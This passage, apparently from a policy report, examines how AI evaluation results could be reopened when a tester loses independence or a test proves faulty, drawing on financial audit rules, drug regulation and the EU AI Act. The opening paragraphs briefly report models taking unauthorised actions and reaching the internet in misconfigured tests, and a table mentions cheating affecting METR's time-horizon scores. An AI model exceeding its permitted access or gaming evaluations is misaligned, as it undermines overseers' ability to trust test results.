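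The records of those runs already existed, so reading them promptly could have revealed both cases sooner. But someone needs a reason to read them, and testers often check only whether a model completed its task, particularly when there are thousands of transcripts. A passing mark can therefore stand for months even though the records contain evidence that the model did something nobody had authorised.

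Conclusions drawn from a misconfigured test may also need to change. If testers meant to measure a model's abilities in an isolated exercise but it could reach the internet, it may have found help there and looked more capable, or wasted effort on the wrong target and looked less capable. A reviewer couldn't tell which happened from the score alone, and would have to read the transcripts or repeat the test with the fault fixed.

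Anthropic disclosed the breaches a few months before it listed its shares, against its immediate interest, which is some evidence of candour. But outsiders need to know how a developer carried out such a review before they can rely on it. They need to know how many runs it covered, because three incidents among 100 runs would suggest a common problem and three among a million a rare one. They also need to know whether the reviewers read every run or only those that an automated search had flagged. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had to ask OpenAI for missing transcripts, which shows why someone other than the developer should be able to check.

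### Which rechecks changed a decision?

| Result | Effect on the number | Decision that followed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | From over 25% to about 10% | Epoch promised earlier disclosure of funding and access | Unclear, because several conditions may have changed at once |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | From 2nd place to 32nd | LMArena changed its rules, and Meta reportedly sidelined the team | Clear: Meta had entered a different version |
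| SWE-bench Verified | No corrected scores | OpenAI stopped using it | Clear: leaked tasks and faulty checks, though their combined effect is unknown |
| METR's recent time horizons | Down by up to 20% | METR revised its estimates | Clear: a modelling fault |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | About 11, 71 or more than 270 hours | METR endorsed none of the figures | Clear: the treatment of cheating |
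| Anthropic's and Irregular's tests | No new score | The developers disclosed the incidents months later | Misconfigured tests at Anthropic; less clear in Google's case |

The size of a correction was a poor guide to its consequences. The o3 score fell by more than half, but OpenAI had said from the start that the original score relied on an unusually large amount of computing power. The main lasting change was in how Epoch disclosed its funding. The audit of SWE-bench Verified produced no new score for any model, yet it led OpenAI to abandon a test that much of the industry had used to measure progress.

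No developer is known to have withdrawn a model because of these rechecks. One likely reason is that most of the disputed scores were for mathematics, coding or conversation, where a customer who learns that a model is worse than advertised can choose another. Published rechecks of findings that a model was not dangerous are much harder to find. The tasks and transcripts behind those findings are often confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests as easily as LMArena rechecked Meta's entry. The lack of reversals is therefore weak evidence that those findings were right.

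## How do finance and medicine reopen past tests?

LMArena, Epoch AI and METR rechecked AI results voluntarily, but in finance and medicine a standing rule or a regulator can require a recheck. A US rating agency must review a rating if someone who worked on it moves to the company it rated. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines because it no longer trusted the firm that had tested them. Both fields have had to settle practical questions that AI evaluators are only beginning to face, such as who starts a review, how quickly, and whether people can keep using the product in the meantime.

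### When a credit analyst changes jobs

In a look-back review, an organisation re-examines its past work after finding a conflict of interest. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, requires rating agencies to have procedures for such reviews. According to the trade publication CFO, the aim is to find out whether the prospect of a job with the rated company influenced an analyst. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia later measured this bias.

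Section 15E(h)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78o–7) requires a credit rating agency to review a rating when a former employee who helped determine it works for the rated company, or for a firm that issued, underwrote or sponsored the rated security. The requirement applies if the employee worked on the ratings of that company or security during the year before the agency acted on one of them. The agency must determine whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if appropriate.

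Suppose an analyst helps rate a manufacturer's bonds in January, the rating agency upgrades them in March, and the analyst joins the manufacturer in June. The agency has to review the March upgrade even if nobody suspects anything. The analyst's rank doesn't matter, because the law covers anyone who took part "in any capacity".

If the review finds that a conflict of interest influenced the rating, Rule 17g-8(c) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires the rating agency to promptly publish either a revised rating or an affirmation of the old one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). If the rating agency has done neither within 15 calendar days of discovering the influence, it must place the rating on watch and state publicly that a conflict of interest is the reason. Investors can keep trading the bond, but they know its rating is in doubt.

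The 15 days start only when the agency discovers that a conflict influenced the rating. The rule sets no deadline for finishing the review, so an agency that investigates slowly can delay the warning for months. The agency also has two reasons to find nothing, because it reviews its own work and pays for the review. The same law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, so the SEC can't supply a better one. It must check the agency's conflict-of-interest policy at least once a year, and it can also check how well the agency applies its look-back procedures.

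A separate reporting duty makes the self-review easier to trust. A rating agency must tell the SEC when someone who worked there in the past five years takes a job with a company it rated in the 12 months before the move. The duty covers senior officers, anyone who helped rate that company, and the supervisors of those who did. The SEC then publishes the report, so an investor can ask about a particular move even if the agency hasn't announced a review. AI evaluators could publish a similar list at very little cost.

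The look-back duty, however, covers only job moves. If the analyst had owned the manufacturer's shares and stayed at the agency, this rule would not require a review, though other conflict rules might apply.

### Facts that come out after an audit

Company auditors have a broader duty that depends much more on judgement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, describes this duty in standard AS 2905, *Subsequent Discovery of Facts Existing at the Date of the Auditor's Report*. Auditors don't have to keep investigating after they sign a report. But if they learn of information they would have investigated had it come up during the audit, they must find out, as soon as practicable, whether it is reliable and whether the facts it describes already existed on the date of the report.

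Suppose an auditor signs a report in March and learns in September that the client's largest customer was already insolvent in February. AS 2905 applies because this is a late disclosure. If the customer had instead become insolvent in May, the insolvency would be a later change and the standard would not apply.

The auditor must act if the fact would have affected the report and people now relying on the accounts, or likely to, would consider it important. The auditor should also consider how old the accounts are, since few people may still be using old ones.

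If the client can work out the effect quickly, it issues revised accounts with a revised audit report, generally only for the most recent period. If the next accounts are about to appear, the correction can go in them instead. If the investigation will take a long time and a revision looks necessary, the client should tell people straight away not to rely on the old accounts. An AI developer could similarly warn customers that a system card result is under review, without waiting for a re-test.

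If a client refuses to disclose the problem, the auditor, under the standard, notifies every member of the board. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then tells the client to stop attaching the audit report to the accounts, and warns regulators and anyone known to be relying on the report. These warnings should be factual and avoid comment on anybody's conduct or motives. If the client has blocked the investigation, the auditor can say so and add that the report should not be relied on if the information about the problem is true. An AI tester might not be free to issue even that warning if its contract resembles METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI the right to block some conclusions.

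AS 2905 still relies on auditors to decide that their own reports were wrong, a decision that may expose them to lawsuits. It is also written for facts about the client's accounts, so it is hard to apply to an auditor's secret shareholding in the client. One of its tests is whether the fact was missing from the financial statements, where an auditor's personal investments would never appear.

The PCAOB deals with faults in the audit itself separately. Its older standard, *Consideration of Omitted Procedures After the Report Date*, covers an auditor who realises that a necessary check was never done, although nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. The replacement, *Responding to Engagement Deficiencies After Issuance of the Auditor's Report*, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It applies to a deficient audit unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. Including the report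 in the company's most recent SEC filing normally counts as evidence that people are relying on it. By the same reasoning, a developer that still links to an evaluation from its product page would struggle to claim that the evaluation is no longer in use.

### Re-auditing the clients of BF Borgers

In May 2024, the SEC found that the audit firm BF Borgers had fallen short of PCAOB standards in its work for at least 75% of more than 1,500 public filings (SEC, 2024). The filings were made by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and documented planning meetings that never took place. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, agreed to pay a total of $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing for SEC filings.

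*Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), which SEC staff published the same day, explained what BF Borgers's clients had to do. A company had to report the firm's resignation or dismissal within four business days, then hire a qualified replacement. Every year shown in a new annual report needed an audit by an acceptable firm, so a company that presented two years of accounts might need a second audit of a year it had already paid BF Borgers to audit.

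The SEC was more lenient about documents already in circulation. Companies did not have to amend old filings solely because of the ban, though they had to consider whether those filings contained errors. A company waiting for approval to sell new securities had to replace the BF Borgers audits first. For an AI system, the equivalent would be for the developer to let existing customers keep using it but not add new customers or riskier uses until someone repeats the test.

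Replacement auditors were scarce. Companies that can't file a quarterly report on time normally get five extra calendar days, but in an order of May 20, the SEC (2024) gave affected companies 30 days if they had given notice in time, citing the "finite number of qualified replacement accountants". The companies had to hire these accountants themselves, even though the SEC had also accused BF Borgers of lying to its clients. Duflo and colleagues found the same basic arrangement, in which the client chooses and pays the auditor, very unreliable in Gujarat.

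The new audits probably helped uncover some wrong accounts. A study that Jenkins (2025) summarises counted 479 restatements, or corrections to published accounts, in 2024, up from 434 the year before. Former BF Borgers clients were associated with 41 of them, so at most about 11% of the firm's 369 clients restated their accounts that year. More may have done so in 2025, and some may have stopped filing before anyone found their errors. Still, the figures fit the idea that a worthless audit removes a reason to believe the accounts without making them false.

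### An investigator with a stake in the drug

Since February 2, 1999, companies applying to sell a medical product in the US have had to disclose certain financial interests of the investigators who ran their clinical studies, or certify that there were none, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The requirement covers new drugs, biological products and medical devices, as eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* notes. If a company provides neither a disclosure nor a certification, and doesn't explain why it couldn't get the information, the FDA may refuse to consider the application.

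Disclosure alone doesn't disqualify a study. Under section 54.5 of the same regulations, the FDA acts if an investigator's financial interests raise a serious question about the integrity of the data. It can audit that investigator's data, ask the company for further analyses, request additional independent studies or refuse to base a decision on the study. FindLaw's *Agency evaluation of financial interests* reproduces the list. The FDA can take these measures in any order, and the list sets no deadlines.

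A further analysis may settle the matter with little effort. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 300 patients and a placebo to another 300, and 60% recover on the drug compared with 50% on the placebo. The difference of 10 percentage points is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The FDA then learns that one investigator owned shares in the drug's maker. That investigator treated 30 patients in each group, and 27 recovered on the drug compared with 12 on the placebo.

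Without those 60 patients, the recovery rates are 56.7% and 51.1%. The difference falls to 5.6 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The original conclusion therefore depended on data from the person with the conflict, and the FDA would have good reason to ask for another study. If the difference had stayed near 10 points, the shares would have mattered much less. A reviewer could do the same with an AI evaluation by removing the scores a conflicted tester assigned, if the records show who assigned each score.

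The rule usually applies before a product goes on sale. The study may be finished, but the FDA has not yet made its decision, so it can ask for more evidence without taking anything away from patients. European regulators had a harder problem with medicines that people were already taking.

### The generic medicines tested by GVK and Synapse

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine usually relies on a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original trials. The study tests whether the generic delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the body, at the same rate, as the original medicine. Companies often pay a contract research organisation to run it.

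GVK Biosciences ran such studies in Hyderabad, India. After the French medicines agency inspected the site, the EMA's committee on human medicines examined more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio*. In January 2015 the committee recommended suspending about 700 of them. The other 300 or so could stay on the market because other sources provided enough evidence.

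The committee had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. It acted because the irregularities had been systematic over five years, so it could not assume that the remaining studies were sound. Companies could ask for a re-examination. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015) reports that the committee cleared only one medicine, Bivolet 5 mg tablets, in May 2015. CPHI Online's *GVK Biosciences* reports that about 700 forms and strengths remained on the list. The recommendation then went to the European Commission for a decision binding on every member state.

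Medicines that patients could not do without were an exception. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* explains that national authorities decided which medicines were critical in their own countries, because a medicine with many substitutes in one country may have none in another. Companies then had 12 months to submit new data.

The EMA used much the same approach with Synapse Labs, a contract research organisation in Pune. An inspection had found irregularities in the study data and weaknesses in the documentation and computer systems, according to EMA's *Synapse*. The agency began reviewing more than 400 medicines in July 2023 at the request of the Spanish authorities, according to GMP Compliance's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. EMA's committee recommended suspending many of them in December and confirmed this in March 2024 after a re-examination.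 The Commission asked member states to carry out the suspensions on May 24, about ten months after the review began, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks for authorisation of non-compliant generic medicines*.

The exception for critical medicines was more generous this time. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* explains that national authorities could delay suspending a critical medicine for up to two years, but the company had to submit new bioequivalence data within one year. The second year presumably left time to assess the data before patients lost the medicine.

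### Automatic review or case-by-case judgement

None of these rules gives reviewers a separate source of money, so the cost mostly falls on whoever has to do the work.

| Rule or case | Trigger | First step | Deadline | Who bears the cost | The product meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back duty | A former analyst works for a company they helped rate | The agency reviews its rating | 15 days after finding influence, to revise, affirm or put on watch | The agency | The bond keeps trading |
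| AS 2905 | The auditor learns of a fact that already existed | The auditor checks the fact | As soon as practicable | Auditor and client, for their own parts | The accounts stay public, if necessary with a warning |
| BF Borgers | The SEC bans the auditor | Clients hire a new one | Four business days to report the change; up to 30 extra days for some quarterly reports | The clients | Old filings can stand, but new ones need acceptable audits |
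| 21 CFR 54.5 | An investigator's interests raise a serious question about the data | The FDA chooses a measure | None | The FDA for its audits, the applicant for new studies | Usually not yet on sale |
| GVK and Synapse | An inspection finds unreliable studies | The EMA looks for other evidence on each medicine | One year to replace data on critical medicines | The companies | Suspended, unless other data exist or patients need it |

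The look-back duty is the only one of these that operates automatically. Nobody has to accuse the analyst of anything, so a review is routine and carries little stigma. A busy or embarrassed manager also can't decide to skip it. However, the agency has to review many ratings that were sound.

For AI testers, reopening past tests could take a modest amount of work if they start with a short review. Suppose a testing organisation employs 40 people, four of them leave for developers each year, and each worked on six relevant evaluations in their last year. If a colleague spends two days on each evaluation, reading the scoring notes and comparing the summary with the results, the 24 reviews would take 48 working days a year, or roughly a fifth of one person's time. Repeating all 24 evaluations would take far more work.

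Case-by-case judgement can deal with conflicts that nobody thought to put in a rule, such as a hidden loan or a disputed publication clause. It can also fit the response to the damage, as the FDA does when it asks for an analysis rather than a new trial. But someone has to notice the problem and be willing to act. An auditor applying AS 2905 may find it convenient to conclude that nobody would care about a mistake. The FDA has less reason to protect the study, because it didn't run the study and doesn't sell the drug.

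The most drastic measures in the table, including the EMA's suspension of the GVK medicines and the SEC's ban on BF Borgers, followed evidence of bad work. Drug companies had paid GVK and clients had paid BF Borgers, but these arrangements were normal and were not why the regulators acted. A suspicious tie led at most to a closer look at the data or a request for a new study, unless the FDA found the problem serious enough to disregard the study.

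### Suspension or continued use

The EMA could recommend suspending 700 forms and strengths despite having no evidence of harm because, without a bioequivalence study, nobody could show that each generic matched the original. For most of them, patients could also switch to another product, so a suspension did them little harm. Where there was no good substitute, stopping treatment could be more dangerous than taking a generic that lacked this evidence.

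The 300 or so that stayed on the market had other data to support them. An AI developer could protect its customers from a similar suspension by commissioning evaluations from two separately funded testers that use different tasks. If one tester lost credibility, the other's result might be enough to keep the system in use.

Suspending a medicine also doesn't necessarily remove it from pharmacies or people's homes. EMA's *Synchron Research Service*, which dealt with another discredited research firm, left each member state to decide whether to also order a recall. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it for every user at once, which is much easier than recalling a medicine. If the developer has let people download the model, as Meta did with Llama 4, it cannot get the copies back. A reviewer would have to rely on public warnings and the companies that host those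 copies.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A medicine or a set of accounts stays the same long enough for a slow review to be useful. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had 12 months to replace a discredited test of GPT-6 Astra, many customers would probably have moved to a newer model before the new result arrived. AI tests can often be much faster than studies on human volunteers, so a deadline of weeks would be more sensible.

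The old result could still matter after customers have stopped using the model, because the developer may have used it to decide that later models built from the same one needed no extra safeguards. The PCAOB's habit of revising only the latest accounts suggests correcting the current model's safety case and tracing the faulty result back only as far as that case depends on it. But someone may still need to test the old model. An accountant can examine 2022 invoices in 2024, but an AI tester can't retest an old model if the developer has deleted it or no longer knows which filters it used.

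Reviewers in AI also lack an agreed measure of how large an error has to be before it matters. European regulators generally accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for its delivery of the active ingredient, relative to the original's, falls between 80% and 125%, so they can check whether corrected data still meet that standard. Accounting judgements are looser, but accountants can compare an error with the company's profit or debts. By contrast, no test score corresponds exactly to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If a re-test lowered a hacking score from 40% to 34%, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether anything important had changed.

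Qualified testers are also much scarcer in AI than in accounting, and even in accounting the SEC had to extend its deadline. Suppose an evaluator loses credibility after testing 12 models that are still in use, and three other organisations could replace it. If each can test one model at a time and needs 20 business days per model, which AEF-1 describes as often necessary, the last re-test would finish after 80 business days, or nearly four months. The three organisations would also have to set aside their work on new models during that time.

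A replacement tester would also need access. BF Borgers's clients had to open their books to a new auditor because the SEC would not accept their next reports otherwise, and drug companies that wanted to keep selling a critical medicine had to supply new data. Apart from under European rules on AI certifiers, regulators can seldom make a similar demand about an AI evaluation. The replacement tester generally has to ask the developer, which may prefer to release the next model and let the doubtful result go out of date.

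## What do AI laws and company policies require today?

European Union law sometimes requires an AI system's test result to be reviewed again when the tester is found to have had a hidden tie to the developer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a procedure for certificates whose issuer turns out not to be independent. This procedure covers few systems, and most of the act's other triggers for reassessment depend on a change in the system or its risks. In the United States, the nearest thing to a national standard is a voluntary accord, and California is only starting to regulate testers.

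### Who certifies AI systems in Europe

The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. In some cases an outside organisation (a "notified body") carries out the assessment and issues a certificate.

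The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Neither its top managers nor its assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. The body must also avoid any work that might compromise its judgement, especially consultancy. If Claude needed a certificate from a notified body, Accenture could probably not issue it, because Accenture sells products built on Claude.

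But Article 31 doesn't stop a provider from paying the body that assesses it. A provider of a biometric system can normally choose any notified body it likes, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, whose audits passed most excess pollution readings.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, changes one of those features, who chooses the assessor, for some systems. If a company builds both a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and the high-risk system that runs on it, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, so it can't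 show how much it helps to change only who chooses.

Many high-risk systems never get an outside assessment. Apart from biometrics, the stand-alone uses that the act lists as high-risk, including employment and education, need only an internal check by the provider. For example, the law doesn't require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have an independent tester, so there is no required tester whose independence could change. The Commission can later require outside assessments for these uses, after considering how well the internal checks work and whether enough notified bodies exist.

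Under the AI Act, high-risk AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's certification process. Where the product's own law lets manufacturers skip an outside assessment, they can still skip it if they have applied the official technical standards covering all the AI Act's requirements.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

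### When a certifier loses its status

Under *Article 36* of the EU AI Act, the national authority that approved a notified body must investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to think the body no longer meets the independence rules. The authority must also let the body respond. If the authority concludes that the body does not meet them, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status, depending on how serious the failure is.

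The Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024) requires notified bodies to report any circumstances that affect the conditions of their approval, so a body that a developer had just bought would have to report the sale. The Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt that a body still meets the rules, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 37 Challenge to the competence of notified bodies* (2024).

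What happens to existing certificates depends on how the body lost its status.

| What happens to the notified body | What happens to its certificates | New assessment under Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| It closes voluntarily | They can last nine months if another body takes responsibility for the systems | A full one within those nine months |
| The authority suspends or restricts it | They stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for a remedy, or if a capable body keeps monitoring them | None required |
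| The authority withdraws its status | They can last nine months if a national authority confirms there is no risk and another body takes over at once | Within 12 months |
| It issued a certificate "unduly" | The authority makes the body suspend or withdraw the certificate | Not specified |

Suppose a notified body certifies a facial recognition system in January 2028. The system's provider buys the body in March 2029, and the authority withdraws the body's status on June 1, 2029. Because the purchase came after certification, it is no reason to think the certificate was wrong when the body issued it. The certificate can stay valid until March 1, 2030 if the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes over. The new body has until June 1, 2030 to finish its assessment. Since the certificate expires three months before that, the provider may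 need one of the three-month extensions that the authority can grant.

Now suppose the provider had secretly owned part of the body since 2027. This is late disclosure, and the body was not independent when it issued the certificate. The authority could then treat the certificate as unduly issued, and the provider would lose the nine-month grace period. The body would have to suspend or withdraw the certificate within a reasonable period set by the authority.

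Article 36 doesn't define "unduly issued", which could cover every certificate from a body that shouldn't have been issuing them, or only certificates for systems that should have failed. The broad reading is easier to apply because nobody has to re-test a system before acting, and it gives providers a strong reason not to hide a tie to their tester. The narrow reading fits better with the article's stated aim of ensuring that systems on the market continue to meet the requirements. It would also spare a provider that didn't know about its tester's conflict. But it requires someone to reopen each certificate to find out which systems should have failed, and Article 36 doesn't specify who would do that or who would pay.

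The treatment of suspended bodies is also odd. When a body closes for ordinary business reasons, its successor must fully reassess every system. But if the authority suspends a body for losing its independence, the certificates can stay valid without any new assessment, provided the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk. It is hard to see how the authority could know that so quickly without relying on the suspended body's own files.

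Those files at least have some protection, because when a body loses its status, the authority must take steps to preserve the body's records and make them available to other authorities on request. A developer that bought its tester would therefore have more trouble keeping the old transcripts and scoring notes from a reviewer.

The authority has three months to report to the Commission and the other EU countries on how the change affects existing certificates. The body has ten days to tell the providers it certified. But Article 36 does not require anyone to tell the people who use the certified systems. An airport that relied on the facial recognition system might hear about the withdrawal only from the company that sold the system. By contrast, a US rating agency that finds a conflict must publicly place any unresolved rating on watch.

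### New versions and expiry dates

None of the act's other triggers for reassessing a high-risk system involve the tester. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives as examples a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and a change in the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count. The sale of a tester changes neither the system nor its purpose, so it isn't a substantial modification.

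Certificates also expire after at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, and extending one requires a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. This requirement applies even if a conflict of interest remains hidden. But four years is a long time in AI, and the provider of a biometric system could choose the same notified body again if nobody had challenged that body's status.

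A notified body can act sooner if it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements. It must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body that issued the certificate makes this decision, which helps when the system has changed because the body already knows the system. But if the body's own independence is in doubt, someone else has to start the review.

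Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the new start dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, even if its developer were found to have paid for a favourable test.

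### When the Commission tests a model itself

General-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, come under a separate part of the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are those serious enough to matter across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

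A re-test under these powers wouldn't need the developer's permission, unlike almost every test by an outside evaluator described so far. But the AI Office can decide not to re-test, and the act doesn't list a compromised tester as a reason for re-testing.

An evaluation can start with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

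These grounds don't fit a discredited test well. If a pass on a bioweapons test proves worthless, people have lost a reason to think the model is safe, but they haven't identified a concrete risk. The panel could include the tester's conflict of interest among the facts in its alert, but it would probably need some evidence about the model too.

The AI Office's power to check compliance looks more promising. Providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a provider that relied on a compromised test may not have assessed them properly. Suppose a former employee reveals that a provider ran a hazard test ten times and published only the lowest score. The AI Office could ask for the other nine results and evaluate the model itself if the provider's answer was inadequate.

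### Who tests for the Commission

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and it set out the conditions in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. The Commission must also consider the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Each expert makes a declaration of interests.

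A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them. A stricter rule might have left the Commission with very few people to appoint. METR, for example, signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and other organisations with recent experience of unreleased models have probably signed similar agreements. A sale or job still under discussion isn't a contract, so the Commission might learn of it only from the declaration.

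If a material change casts serious doubt on an expert's independence, the Commission can end the appointment. But the rule doesn't specify how to treat work the expert has already done. If an expert spent ten weeks testing a model and then accepted a job with its developer, the Commission could find a replacement but would have to decide for itself whether to keep the existing results. Rating agencies, by contrast, must review an analyst's past ratings after a similar move.

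The regulation lets the model's provider object to an expert and mentions nobody else who can. This works well for catching experts who are biased against the provider, for instance because they have worked for a competitor. But a provider has little reason to object to an expert who is biased in its favor, and that bias is the greater worry when an evaluation finds nothing wrong.

The access rules are much stronger. The Commission can ask for everything a provider's own employees can use, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal the testers' activity. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the broadest access that Anthropic has announced, but it excludes details of model architecture.

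### Reopening a closed case

European law has explicit rules for reopening some official decisions. The Commission can open proceedings that may lead to a fine against the provider of a general-purpose model, and close them if it finds no grounds for a fine. The July regulation lets it reopen them if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the agreed measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

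If a provider secretly owned part of its tester but told the Commission the tester was independent, it would have supplied misleading information. If it instead bought the tester after the case closed, it would not have misled anyone, and the purchase wouldn't change the model's risks. The regulation's list of grounds for reopening a case is not exhaustive, so the Commission could still try to reopen this one, but it would have to justify doing so on another ground.

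The Omnibus has a broader rule for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a company under investigation offers commitments about such a system, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case, on request or on its own initiative, if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if any fact on which the decision was based has changed materially.

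The last ground could cover a later loss of independence. Suppose the AI Office closes an investigation into a chatbot because the developer has promised quarterly tests by a named outside evaluator. If the developer then bought the evaluator, a fact the decision relied on would have changed, even if the chatbot hadn't. The AI Office must publish the main content of these decisions, so a competitor or campaign group could cite this change when asking it to reopen the case. If the published decision mentioned only "regular testing", they would find it much harder to argue that the evaluator's independence had mattered.

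The AI Office can also order a company it supervises to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance, which would help with a review years later. If the company ignores a binding commitment, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income. Anthropic's old pledge to pause development was not backed by such penalties, because it was part of a company policy and no regulator had made it binding.

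### What the Code of Practice leaves open

Providers of general-purpose models can use a Code of Practice to show how they meet their obligations, and the Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed it. The code calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code allows "appropriate" to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, without specifying what a tester should receive in each case.

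One proposal would fill the gap with three levels of access for testers. At the lowest level, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, which might be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to the model's inner workings and suits a significant jump in capability. The highest level gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and suits cases where the decision to release the model depends on the test.

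All three levels depend on how capable or risky the model is. A minor update would normally call for only the lowest level, but that would be a bad choice if the update's safety case relied on a discredited test of the previous model. A replacement tester would then need at least as much access as the first tester had, or it could miss the same problems because it had less access.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping stable access to a model after newer versions have replaced it, so that outsiders can repeat earlier tests. This would be especially useful when disclosure comes late, because the developer may already have replaced the model. They are less convincing when they argue that outside reviewers help to ensure impartiality because such reviewers have no clear conflict of interest. Access can itself create a conflict if the tester hopes to be invited back.

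### American licences and promises

In late September 2026, President Donald Trump presented a one-page accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026). If a company's evaluator lost its independence, nobody could use the accord to force the company to repeat a test.

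Some lawmakers want the government to license the evaluators instead. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments authorise independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The idea is a central part of the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for IVOs and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs.

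Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would help because an evaluator that passed everything could lose its whole business, not just one client. But evaluators would still be tempted to rubber-stamp if developers continued to choose and pay them. The licensing authority would have to catch bad work often enough to deter this, probably by repeating some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

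The industry's support for the idea deserves some caution. Fathom helped draft the federal bill, and OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors that it supported the IVO provision. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, while OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, when its endorsement could hardly affect the outcome. Developers might prefer licensed evaluators because they think independent testing is necessary, or because a licensed evaluator's approval would help them if something went wrong.

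For anyone relying on an old result, the most important detail in a licensing law is how it treats an evaluator's earlier findings after the evaluator loses its licence. When US financial regulators banned BF Borgers, they let old filings stand but required new audits for new filings. Article 36 distinguishes sound certificates from those a body should never have issued. A US law could follow either model. Without a rule on earlier findings, losing a licence would only stop the evaluator from doing more work.

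A register of auditors can help even without a rule on past findings, if it gives the date and reason for each removal. A customer holding a report from two years ago could then check whether the auditor already had a conflict of interest when it wrote the report. A list of only current auditors would be of little use to that customer.

### What developers require of themselves

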